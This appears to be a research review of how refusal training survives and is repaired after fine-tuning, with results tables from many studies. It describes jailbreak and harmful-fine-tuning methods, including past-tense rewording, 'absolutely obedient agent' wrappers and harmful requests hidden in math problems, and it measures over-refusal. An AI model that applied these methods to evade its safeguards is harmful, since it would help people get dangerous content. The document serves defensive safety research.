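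Still, the choice of example seems to matter fairly little. Searches in three other safety collections found examples that worked about as well. One pairs "Tell me something bad." with the answer "I don't understand what you're asking for." This is barely a refusal and names no harm, yet it lowered ASR from above 95% to 0.0% on two Llama models and from 98.5% to 19.6% on Mistral.

### One example from each category

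In another experiment, the researchers damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful examples and repaired it with one example from each category in turn. The second column gives the topic of each category's request, as listed in their appendix. The last column gives GPT-4's average harmfulness grade for answers on AdvBench, from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully).

| Category of the example | Topic of the listed request | ASR | Harm grade |
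|---|---|---|---|
| None (damaged model) | | 95.2% | 4.90 |
| Illegal activity | Counterfeiting money | 0.6% | 1.10 |
| Privacy violation | A private citizen's personal data | 1.2% | 1.28 |
| Fraud and deception | Scamming people online | 3.0% | 1.36 |
| Physical harm | Building a bomb | 3.3% | 1.51 |
| Child abuse content | Exploitation of minors | 3.3% | 1.62 |
| Political campaigning | Propaganda for a candidate | 5.8% | 1.73 |
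| Adult content | Explicit sexual text | 8.2% | 1.82 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | A speech inciting racial violence | 12.4% | 1.95 |
| Economic harm | Manipulating the stock market | 12.4% | 2.07 |
| Tailored financial advice | Putting retirement savings into cryptocurrency | 15.2% | 2.31 |
| Malware | Ransomware code | 16.4% | 2.61 |
| General 1 | Bypassing security checks | 0.0% | 1.00 |
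| General 2 | Doing something harmful or illegal | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| General 3 | Causing damage | 0.3% | 1.02 |

Even the weakest example in this table transferred widely. HEx-PHI divides its 330 requests into eleven categories of 30 each. The damaged model gave harmful answers to 314 of them, and the malware example reduced that to 54. If it had restored refusal only for malware, at least 284 harmful answers would have remained, an ASR of 86%. Even if all 54 came from the other ten categories, the model would still have given no harmful answer to 246 of those 300 requests, or 82% (author's calculation), which memorizing one pair or learning one topic can't explain.

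The transfer was uneven, though. The starting model's ASR was 0.0%, so the malware example left a substantial gap. With 330 test requests, the difference between 0.6% and 16.4% is much too large to be chance, but the order among the four weakest examples means little.

Each category has only one example, and the examples differ in phrasing as well as topic, so the results can't show whether some categories teach refusal better than others. In the appendix's list, the requests about counterfeiting, bombs and scams and all three general requests open with "How", and none of these left an ASR above 3.3%. The requests for a hateful speech and for ransomware are commands, and they left much higher ASRs, but the request for personal data is also a command and left a low one. The paper describes the listed pairs as representative, so they may not be exactly the ones used in training. Separating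 the effect of topic from that of phrasing would require several different examples per category.

The ASR figures also cover the whole test set, so the 54 harmful answers after the malware example could be spread over all the categories or concentrated in two. A breakdown by category would show which kinds of harm each example affected. Zhang, He and colleagues could have produced one without new training by recounting the answers they already had.

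### The explanation from gradients

Zhang, He and colleagues explain the transfer by looking at the gradient, which records how each weight should change to make the refusal more likely. For one weight matrix in the network, the gradient is a matrix too. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix $g$ into a sum of simple patterns:

$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each pattern changes how strongly the layer responds along one output direction $u_i$ when its input points along $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's strength, and the patterns come in order from strongest to weakest. If the first few values are large and the rest close to zero, the whole update acts along only a few directions. A simple measure of this is the share of the total held by the top $k$ patterns:

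$$\mathrm{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2}$$

For a single refusal, the top 20 directions held 86% of the total in Llama-2, 92% in Llama-3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen, although matrices of this size have thousands of possible directions.

The next step compares one example's directions with those of the average gradient over the whole safety set. If $U$ holds the output directions for the single example and $\bar U$ those for the set, the overlap is

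$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U^\top \bar U \rVert_F^2}{\min(\mathrm{rank}\, U,\ \mathrm{rank}\, \bar U)}$$

where the numerator adds up the squared agreement between every pair of directions. The result is 0 when the two sets of directions are at right angles, and 1 when one set lies entirely within the space spanned by the other.

| Model | General 1 | General 2 | General 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
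| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

According to this explanation, training on refusals about different subjects changes the weights in nearly the same few directions, so one refusal can substitute for the whole set.

These figures are weaker support than they appear. A matrix's gradient is a sum of one simple pattern per token, so the gradient from any short exchange has few directions. A harmless example, such as a cake recipe, would probably give similar figures, but the paper reports them only for safety examples. The overlap also ignores sign, so two gradients could share all their directions and still push the weights in opposite ways. And the paper gives the overlap only for the three general examples, which all worked. The account implies that the malware example should overlap less with the full set than the counterfeiting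 example does. Measuring those two overlaps would be a good test, because they could be compared with the results in the table above.

In a more convincing experiment, the researchers changed the weights directly instead of training on the refusal. They added only the strongest directions of the refusal's gradient to the damaged model, scaled by a coefficient $\alpha$. They report that about 20 directions were enough to bring safety back to its earlier level in these models. The paper also proves that the number of training steps depends on how many directions matter and not on the size of the model. This fits the finding that 7-, 13- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 all converged within ten passes. But the theorem assumes that the number of directions is small, and it concerns how quickly the training loss falls, not how the model responds to other requests.

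### Whether the knowledge was already in the model

A natural argument from the one-example result is that replay relies on a standard of harm the model had all along. The example is a dozen words about security checks, so it can't have taught the model that hate speech, fraud or explosives are harmful. Yet after the repair, the model refuses requests about all of them and still answers ordinary requests, so it must be separating the two by some standard that the example didn't supply.

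The evidence is weakest on whether the repaired model separates harmful from harmless requests. Its task scores do show that it doesn't refuse everything. Llama-3.1 scored 84.9 on GSM8K both before and after the repair, and its SQL and summary scores didn't change either. Llama-2's MMLU score moved from 45.78 to 45.76, and its grade on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, moved from 7.15 to 7.16. These scores could have collapsed, since Xue and colleagues' model came to refuse nearly all GSM8K problems.

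But a school mathematics problem looks nothing like a dangerous request, and Zhang, He and colleagues did not run XSTest, OR-Bench or any other test of harmless requests that sound harmful. They mention over-refusal only once, in an appendix on the coefficient $\alpha$. ASR stayed relatively high when $\alpha$ was below 0.8, because the correction was too weak, and dropped to nearly zero above that. Above 1.2, performance on SQL fell rapidly because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. They recommend a value between 1.0 and 1.2.

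This narrow range suggests a mechanism missing from the argument. Suppose the correction raises the refusal margin $m(x)$ by a similar amount for every request, as general caution would. If the damaged model still gives harmful requests a higher margin than harmless ones, they will cross into refusal first. A moderate increase then looks selective, while a larger one makes the model refuse database questions. The argument's conclusion still holds, because the ranking of requests by harm must have existed before the repair. But this doesn't show that the repair restored the original line between refusing and answering. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are closest to that line, and nobody tested them here.

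"Already in the model" is also ambiguous. The standard could come from the starting model's safety training or from its earlier training text, much of which discusses what is wrong or illegal. Repeating the experiment on a model that never had safety training could help tell these apart. *Safety at One Shot* used only safety-trained models, but *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication. It fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B model, apparently the version without chat training, on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a small number of safety examples. With 50 randomly chosen safety examples, the ASR on SALAD-Bench's jailbreak-style prompts was 50.7%, compared with about 58% with none. Reducing it to 10.5% took 350 safety examples.

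These prompts are harder than HEx-PHI's, and mixing 50 examples into 20,000 is a much weaker treatment than ten passes on one example alone. The same study's Llama 3 runs offer a fairer comparison. With 100 random safety examples, the average harm score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.80 for the base model and 0.83 for the version Meta had already trained as an assistant. Without scores for zero examples, we can't tell how much of this gap existed from the start. Even so, both results suggest that safety examples work much faster on a model that has already learned to refuse.

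### Safety data that made models less safe

Two studies found that dozens of safety examples on many subjects can make a model less safe, which is surprising if a single refusal can repair one. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added one safety example for every hundred task examples, and *GR-SAP* made safety data a tenth of the training mix. Both drew on BeaverTails and Aegis, another public safety collection. The figures are the share of harmful answers, averaged over seven tasks in the first study and five in the second.

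| Study | Model | No safety data | With Aegis | With BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 20.24% | 7.50% | 59.23% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 19.06% | 13.77% | 50.08% |
| | Mistral-7B | 78.75% | 37.77% | 88.31% |
| *GR-SAP* | OLMo-2-7B | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% |
| | Mistral-7B | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% |

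Poor coverage of harms is an unconvincing explanation for BeaverTails, which spans 14 harm categories and is the source of one of the four test sets in *GR-SAP*. With other outside data, the model may learn to refuse some things and not others because the data covers the wrong harms.

The answers are the more likely cause. *GR-SAP* removed BeaverTails examples whose answers were labeled "unsafe" but did not require the remaining answers to be refusals. An answer can be harmless in content and still go along with a harmful request, and training on it teaches the model to comply. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite unsafe BeaverTails answers as refusals, then compared those entries with ones whose original answers were labeled safe. The refusals gave a lower ASR at every sample size. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets also contain different requests, but it suggests that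 the answers matter more than the range of subjects.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues do raise coverage as an explanation for a different result. When they fine-tuned on GSM8K, a small amount of Aegis data cut ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. They suggest this may be because the examples cover too few kinds of risk and the model overfits to them. They did not test this by varying the coverage, and *GR-SAP* found a similar rebound even though its safety examples, which a model generated itself, covered 38 harm topics. On Llama-3 fine-tuned on GSM8K, the rate of harmful answers to WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the safety share of the mix increased from a tenth towards three tenths.

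The results for separate tasks are also evidence against coverage as the main factor. Aegis data cut Mistral's ASR from 75.59% to 16.37% for sentence completion, but only from 81.92% to 80.71% for writing code and from 67.53% to 66.67% for translation. The safety data and test requests were the same for all three tasks, so missing harm categories can't explain why the data failed for two of them. A format mismatch between the safety examples and the task data might explain the difference.

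Pham and colleagues tested coverage most directly, comparing random safety examples with sets balanced across harm categories. The intervals are the ones they report over repeated draws.

| Safety examples | Random, ASR | Balanced by category, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.73% ± 2.48 | 49.49% ± 1.84 |
| 100 | 38.67% ± 3.32 | 37.06% ± 4.50 |
| 150 | 27.39% ± 3.67 | 23.40% ± 1.08 |
| 250 | 14.36% ± 2.13 | 13.32% ± 1.94 |
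| 350 | 10.54% ± 1.40 | 10.69% ± 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 7.12% ± 0.88 | 6.37% ± 0.61 |

Balancing the categories helped by at most four points, and even there the intervals overlap slightly. The advantage was gone by 350 examples. The paper calls category diversity crucial, which is a strong word for differences this small. But a random draw of 150 examples already includes most categories, so the comparison tests uneven coverage and can't show what happens when a category is missing. Over-refusal on XSTest rose with the number of examples, so some of the improvement from 50 examples to 1,000 probably came from greater caution.

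Another comparison in *GR-SAP* finds a large difference even with the range of topics held fixed. The starting Llama-3 had answered some of the self-generated harmful requests. When the researchers dropped those requests from the safety data, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.99% of test requests, near the starting model's 3.73%. When they instead kept the requests and replaced the answers with refusals, the figure was 0.58%. So replaying only existing refusals kept the model about as safe as it started, while teaching it new ones made it safer. The first result agrees with the one-example repair but not with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral, which became far stricter. That study differs in both who wrote the refusals and its training settings, so the cause of the disagreement is hard to identify.

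### Taking a whole category out

The cleanest way to study transfer between categories would be to delete one from the safety data and test the model on it, but none of these studies did so. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a safety set that would suit such a test. It is for models that take images as well as text, and has about 3,000 training pairs in four main categories: privacy, risky behavior, deception and hateful speech. Leaving out the privacy pairs, for example, would test whether the model still refuses requests that invade someone's privacy. But Vicuna-7B, one of the language models inside these systems, refused all but 3.3% of AdvBench requests before image training and all but 6.5% after it, so the deleted category would probably not be new to the model.

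*Safety at One Shot* has the same limitation, since Meta had already trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse all kinds of harmful requests. A stricter experiment would remove one harm category from both the original safety training and the replayed examples, then test whether the model still refuses requests in that category. OLMo 2 would suit this experiment because its developers published its training data.

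In a related experiment, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes removing weights from a model, chosen using AdvBench requests in one category, then testing the model on a different HEx-PHI category. The researchers checked by hand that no request belonged to both. According to the paper's full title, the mechanism is shared across harm types, which would help to explain why a single refusal example generalizes so widely. The unevenness may also come partly from inside the model. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found signals specific to each category alongside a general signal of harm, and their effect on refusal varied from model to model.

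## Reworded requests and requests in a new format

One refusal example can restore refusals across many kinds of harm, but most of the tests that showed this used short, direct requests much like the example. Refusals may generalize less well to new wording than to new subjects. Xue and colleagues found that learned refusals of harmless requests become less common as the wording grows less similar to the safety examples, and the same might be true for harmful requests. Changing the tense or layout of a request therefore helps distinguish a model that recognizes harm from one that learned surface cues.

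Three sets of experiments from 2024 bear on this. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all now several generations old.

### Harmful requests inside mathematics problems

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and varied the template text around each problem. The plain format contained little besides the problem. The Alpaca format added a standard introduction and headings. A third added Llama 2's safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful, honest and safe. They then tested each model in each format on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

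| Format in fine-tuning | ASR, plain format | ASR, Alpaca format | ASR, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

In every column, ASR is highest for the model fine-tuned on mathematics in that column's format. The difference is clearest in the last column. The safety prompt kept ASR near 1% in models fine-tuned without it, but the model fine-tuned on mathematics with the safety prompt gave harmful answers to 18.08% of the requests. Fine-tuning seems to lower the refusal margin $m(x)$ most for requests that look like the new task.

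The pattern was less regular in other models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it held for the Alpaca format and the safety prompt but not for the plain format. On Mistral-7B, matching formats always gave the highest ASR, but the gap was large only for the safety prompt. There, ASR was 48.00% with matching formats and 19.00% for the models trained in the other two chat formats.

Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when people use the model. Llama-2 solved 30.0% of the GSM8K problems when it was trained in the plain format and tested with the safety prompt, compared with 33.5% when it had the safety prompt in both training and testing. They acknowledge that they don't yet understand why the method works.

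They then added the 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses from Bianchi and colleagues as safety examples. Most of these requests are a single sentence asking for help with something harmful, which is also the style of AdvBench and DirectHarm4. Training used each safety example once and each GSM8K problem six times, so about one training example in twenty was for safety.

To test a different style, the researchers had GPT-4 write requests that begin like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for something harmful. They kept 100 of these and called the set GSM-Danger. All 100 are variations on one AdvBench request, which asks for a social media post encouraging dangerous behavior, so the harm is familiar and mainly the wording is new.

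The next table covers models tested in the format they were fine-tuned in. As before, the author calculated the recovered share. The paper's DirectHarm4 figures for the safety prompt differ slightly here from those in its first comparison.

| Test | Format | Starting ASR | Without safety examples | With safety examples | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4 | Plain | 2.75% | 11.00% | 0.25% | 1.30 |
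| | Alpaca | 4.75% | 46.42% | 1.25% | 1.08 |
| | Safety prompt | 0.75% | 15.75% | 2.50% | 0.88 |
| GSM-Danger | Plain | 4% | 22% | 14% | 0.44 |
| | Alpaca | 4% | 41% | 13% | 0.76 |
| | Safety prompt | 0% | 38% | 12% | 0.68 |

On direct requests, the safety examples restored about as much refusal as the model had lost, and ASR on AdvBench was 0% in all three formats. On requests inside mathematics problems, the same examples recovered between 44% and 76% of the loss. The model had therefore learned to refuse more than direct requests, but it still gave harmful answers to these requests at least three times as often as the starting model. When the researchers trained in the plain format and tested in the Alpaca format, ASR on GSM-Danger was 28% even with safety examples, so changing the format after fine-tuning doesn't always make a model safer.

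The recovery explanation can't account for these results alone, because it predicts a return to between 0% and 4%. But GSM-Danger differs from ordinary requests in two ways, either of which could explain the shortfall. It looks unlike the safety examples, and it looks like the task data, where the first experiment found the most damage. Putting the same request in a format unlike both, such as a cooking recipe or a legal contract, would have separated the two explanations. The set also covers only one kind of harm, and the safety figures come from a single run, so the differences between 12%, 13% and 14% aren't meaningful.

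### Safety examples rewritten to look like the task

If the damage is worst in the task's own format, the obvious remedy is to put the safety examples into that format. *Do as I Do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested this, mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It considers customers who use a company's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety on purpose. A filter would catch harmful examples, but these customers can change the form of harmless ones.

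The researchers prepared each of several ordinary question sets, such as PIQA's common-sense questions about the physical world, in four forms. The first was the standard form. The second wrapped each question in text that casts the model as an "absolutely obedient agent". For the third, a language model rewrote each question as a command with a full-sentence answer. The fourth combined the rewriting with the obedient-agent text. A content filter flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any version.

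The Paraphrase method shows a language model a few of the customer's examples and asks it to rewrite the safety examples in the same style. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench after fine-tuning on PIQA, with safety data at a mixing rate of 50%.

| Form of the PIQA data | No safety data | Ordinary safety data | Matched safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
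| Obedient agent | 8.27% | 25.19% | 0.19% |
| Commands | 64.42% | 42.88% | 0.19% |
| Commands and obedient agent | 79.81% | 77.12% | 0.19% |

The ordinary and matched safety data came from the same collection, so they differed mainly in form. In the last row, the matched data was an almost perfect defense, while the ordinary data was almost useless. When the researchers varied the amount of safety data, 1% of matched data was enough in most cases to bring ASR below 5%. In some settings, ordinary data left ASR above 40% at every share up to 50%.

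Unmatched safety data sometimes reduced the attack success rate (ASR) too. After fine-tuning on MMLU questions in the combined form, it cut ASR from 51.92% to 5.58%. On GPT-3.5, with 10% safety data, it removed all harmful answers for the command form of PIQA but only cut ASR from 55.96% to 23.85% for the obedient-agent form. Matched data brought ASR to 0.00% in both cases.

Adding ordinary safety data made Llama-2 less safe in two settings. One is the obedient-agent row above. In the other, which used PIQA data split equally among the three manipulated forms, ASR rose from 7.50% to 27.88%. Eiras and colleagues call the second result surprising but do not explain it. The model may have learned to use the format to decide whether to refuse, which would fit the training data if every refusal came in one format and every obedient answer in another. Matched safety data prevents this because both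 kinds of answer then follow the same format.

The harmful test requests also used the format of the fine-tuning data, so the matched safety examples resembled the test requests as well as the fine-tuning task. The near-zero figures show that refusal carries over to new requests in a rehearsed format, but not whether it would carry over to a different format.

More caution is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. The starting model refused 78% of 50 harmless XSTest questions. Models with matched safety data usually refused more of these than models with the other kinds of safety data, but always fewer than the starting model.

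Data in the standard form did no harm to begin with, as ASR on AdvBench stayed at 0.00% for all seven question sets, including GSM8K. Lyu and colleagues also found an ASR of only 0.26% on AdvBench after training Llama-2 on GSM8K in the plain format. The damage they reported was on DirectHarm4. Eiras and colleagues did not use DirectHarm4, and they also trained more gently, with a fifth of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of six.

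In *Multitask Mayhem*, a third study from 2024, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues tested models on requests to write harmful text, write harmful code, translate harmful text and classify harmful text. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless examples of one task, with or without 200 safety examples. The safety examples came either from Bianchi and colleagues again, which only covered writing text, or from a new collection, MultiTaskBench, which covered all four tasks. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful translation requests. Before fine-tuning, the model did so 29.4% of the time.

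| Fine-tuning task | No safety data | Safety examples for writing only | Safety examples for all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 43.1% | 2% | 0% |
| Classifying | 68.6% | 36% | 0% |
| Writing code | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| Translating | 98% | 98% | 35% |

Although none of the ordinary safety examples involved translation, they almost eliminated harmful translations after the model was fine-tuned on summaries. They had no effect after it was fine-tuned on translation. Refusals can therefore generalize to a kind of request that the safety examples never covered, but apparently not when fine-tuning trains the model to fulfill that kind of request. This may help explain why Aegis data hardly protected Mistral on code and translation in the experiments by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues.

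These rates need careful interpretation because there were only 49 translation requests and the judge counted any answer as a success for the attacker. Many of the source texts were hateful statements, and someone might have a good reason to want one translated, such as moderating a forum, so a refusal is not always the better response. The new safety data also reduced the share of harmless requests that Gemini 1.5 Flash answered by about 12 percentage points in two of its four versions, although the other models changed by no more than about four points.

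### From the present tense to the past

A small change in wording can also change a model's response. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned direct requests into questions about how people did the same thing in the past. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote up to 20 versions of each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if any version got a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 74% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o. Allowing up to 20 attempts explains part of the increase, but a single attempt succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o.

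The researchers then checked whether rehearsal could close the gap. They chose 50 of the 100 behaviors at random and collected 394 past-tense versions of them, about eight for each. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and tested it on the other 50 behaviors. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied only the amount of ordinary conversation mixed in. The second column shows that amount, estimated from the percentages (author's calculation). The over-refusal figures come from JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests.

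| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations | ASR, direct requests | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 0% | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 0% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 0% | 61% |

Before this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused all of the harmful requests in their ordinary form, but that refusal did not carry over to the past tense. After the model was trained to refuse past-tense requests about 50 behaviors, it also refused past-tense requests about 50 others. Refusal therefore generalized better across topics than across wordings, which fits the one-example repair. A developer with room for only a few hundred safety examples may gain more from varying their wording than from adding topics.

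A random half of JailbreakBench almost certainly includes behaviors from each of its ten harm categories, so the test shows transfer only to new requests within familiar categories.

The experiment also isn't a test of replay in the usual sense, because no earlier fine-tuning had damaged the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo already failed to refuse most harmful requests in the past tense, so the 394 examples must have extended refusal to that wording rather than restored it. The model's existing ability to recognize harmful requests may still have helped the new refusals spread across topics.

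General caution is a more serious rival explanation, especially for the 30% mix, where the model refused 61% of the harmless requests. The 2% mix is better evidence of selective refusal, because past-tense ASR fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only three. The 5% mix eliminated the remaining harmful answers but raised over-refusal to 22%.

Even the 2% result doesn't show whether the model still answers harmless questions about the past. The harmless test requests match the harmful ones in topic, but the researchers did not convert them to the past tense. A model could have learned to refuse any question about how people used to do something that sounds dangerous. It would then pass the harmful tests but also refuse to answer students asking about the history of poisons, wartime sabotage or bank fraud. A set of harmless past-tense questions would show whether this happened.

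Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the main cause is that refusal training contains few past-tense requests. They also suggest that models represent the tenses differently internally, so training on one does not generalize to the other. Future-tense requests were less effective, with an ASR of 25% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, possibly because safety training includes more hypothetical and future-oriented requests, or because models treat history as less dangerous than plans.

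The results by category fit the surface-cue explanation. Past-tense requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm succeeded almost every time on most models. Those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content succeeded less often, probably because they contain more obvious warning words that remain when the tense changes.

But a question about the past can also be a genuine historical question, and a general answer to it may do little harm. The judges differed in which answers they counted as harmful. For GPT-3.5 Turbo before fine-tuning, the past-tense ASR was 47% instead of 74% under a Llama-3-70B judge with stricter instructions about specific detail. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers, had an ASR of 78% under the GPT-4 judge. According to summaries of its reasoning, it often identified a request as possibly harmful and then treated it as historical.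 Many of its answers were too general to help an attacker much.

### Later results on style and tense

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied requests that specify the form of the output, such as a list or a poem. They removed the phrase specifying the form from 2,134 harmful requests in seven test sets, leaving only the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 gave fewer harmful answers to the shortened requests. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions in one style. The attack success rate rose most for harmful requests in that same style, which extends the earlier finding about prompt formats to the wording of the request itself.

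The exact wording explained only a small part of the effect. After training on instructions that began by asking for a list, the model also became less safe on harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. Its safety fell much less on harmful requests that used the same opening verb but didn't ask for a list. The model seems to have linked compliance to the kind of output requested, which is more abstract than a phrase but unrelated to harm.

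The researchers used this to design safety examples. They added 50 safety examples to 10,000 training instructions and gave the examples the same style phrase as the instructions. They compared this method with the two earlier remedies, adding a safety prompt only at test time and having a language model rewrite the safety examples. The table shows the change in ASR, in percentage points, on harmful requests for poems after fine-tuning on poems.

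| Protection | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| Safety prompt at test time only | +22.7 | +11.2 | +2.1 |
| 50 ordinary safety examples | +8.0 | +16.6 | +19.4 |
| 50 examples rewritten by a language model | +6.6 | +22.4 | +14.8 |
| 50 examples with the matching style phrase | −5.2 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

Only adding the matching phrase kept all three models at least as safe as they started. The rewriting method did much worse here than in the tests by Eiras and colleagues, and on Llama it was worse than leaving the safety examples unchanged. The comparison doesn't isolate the reason, but a language model asked to imitate a few samples may not put the phrase into every example, while inserting it directly guarantees that every example has it. Ordinary examples did well in some other styles. On Llama, they prevented any loss of safety when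 the task was writing lists, but ASR still rose by 9.6 points when the task was drafting legal documents.

Xiao and colleagues also report that the protection extends to styles absent from the training data. They fine-tuned Llama on news stories or legal documents, then tested it on the harmful requests in their original wording and in six styles. Matched examples gave the best safety on both measures. But the six-style average includes the practiced style, so the result on the original wording is better evidence of transfer.

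In some cases the matched examples improved safety rather than just preserving it. On harmful requests for answers in Shakespearean English, they lowered Qwen's ASR to 50.5 points below its starting level. Greater caution could explain part of this drop. Xiao and colleagues measured the quality of answers to everyday instructions but not refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did measure such refusals, using XSTest, while varying the share of safety data in GSM8K fine-tuning. They found that these refusals generally increased as safety improved.

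The gap between tenses has also persisted. *PAST2HARM* (2026) uses past-tense requests to attack models that handle images as well as text. It attributes the gap to safety data written mostly in the present tense and provides matched requests in both tenses for testing.

Training on more refusals of present-tense requests closes the gap only slowly. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the 8B and 70B Llama-3.1 base models, which had no earlier safety training, to answer harmful requests with plain refusals. With 800 such requests, past-tense ASR was 66% for the 8B model and 69% for the 70B model. With 5,000 requests and more ordinary data, it was still 50% and 40%, although the models gave harmful answers to only 3.5% and 1.5% of direct requests.

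Changing the answers helped more. When the 5,000 training answers reasoned through each request before refusing it, past-tense ASR fell to 17% for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. The reasoning followed general guidelines about thinking in steps and checking for safety, and none of the guidelines were about historical questions. This is some evidence that part of the problem is the stock refusal, which a model can learn to produce from superficial features of the request.

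Wang and colleagues argue that models with plain refusal training already have the knowledge they need but fail to use it. To support this, they sampled several answers to each request and took the safest. For the smaller model with plain refusals, past-tense ASR fell from 50% with one answer to 32% with the best of eight and 20% with the best of 64. This supports their argument less than it appears to, because a model that refused at random only 5% of the time would produce at least one refusal in 64 attempts for about 96% of requests (author's calculation), even if it couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The drop from 50% to 17% in single answers is more convincing. However, the study checked for side effects with tests of coding, mathematics and tool use, which don't measure refusals of harmless questions, so some of that drop may come from the model refusing more of those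 too.

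## English refusals tested in other languages

A translation can replace every word of a request while keeping its meaning. If training on English refusals also makes a model refuse harmful requests in Polish or Yoruba, the model can't have learned only English phrases. It could still have learned a more abstract cue, since a multilingual model may represent "bomb" and its Polish equivalent similarly.

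Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would be to fine-tune a chat model on a harmless task while replaying English safety examples, then measure harmful answers and over-refusal in many languages. The nearest evidence comes from studies that repaired models with English refusals, or that trained them on refusals in some languages and tested them in others. These studies suggest English examples restore most lost refusals in European languages but can leave large gaps in some of them. They provide little evidence about English replay in languages with very little training data.

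Testing refusals only in English would miss some of the damage from fine-tuning. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Yet training in languages other than English generally made the same model comply with fewer harmful requests in English. These results complicate the suggestion that safety may not depend on language, which Hawkins and colleagues trace to *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024).

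### Repairing refusals with English examples

The best test of English-only training is *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026). They started with 8B and 70B Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed by deleting the refusal direction. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train each model on 2,889 harmful English requests, each paired with a refusal to favor over a harmful answer. This training was meant to restore the removed refusals rather than replay earlier safety training.

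The test had 1,400 new requests in each of 12 languages. They covered the same 14 harm categories and writing styles as the training data, so the test mainly measures whether refusals generalize across languages. Before the repair, the average ASR was 59.4% for the 8B model and 67.9% for the 70B model. "Original" in the table means the ordinary Llama chat model with its refusals intact.

| Language | 8B original | 8B, English pairs | 70B original | 70B, English pairs | 70B, pairs in all 12 languages |
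|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60% | 0.94% | 3.29% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| German | 0.65% | 1.67% | 0.36% | 1.40% | 0.07% |
| Italian | 2.85% | 2.86% | 2.29% | 3.65% | 0.86% |
| French | 1.55% | 4.29% | 0.93% | 0.36% | 0.07% |
| Spanish | 2.90% | 0.43% | 1.00% | 0.21% | 0.00% |
| Portuguese | 3.55% | 0.36% | 1.79% | 1.36% | 0.00% |
| Polish | 2.25% | 2.04% | 3.29% | 2.12% | 0.55% |
| Czech | 12.95% | 2.41% | 2.79% | 3.19% | 0.47% |
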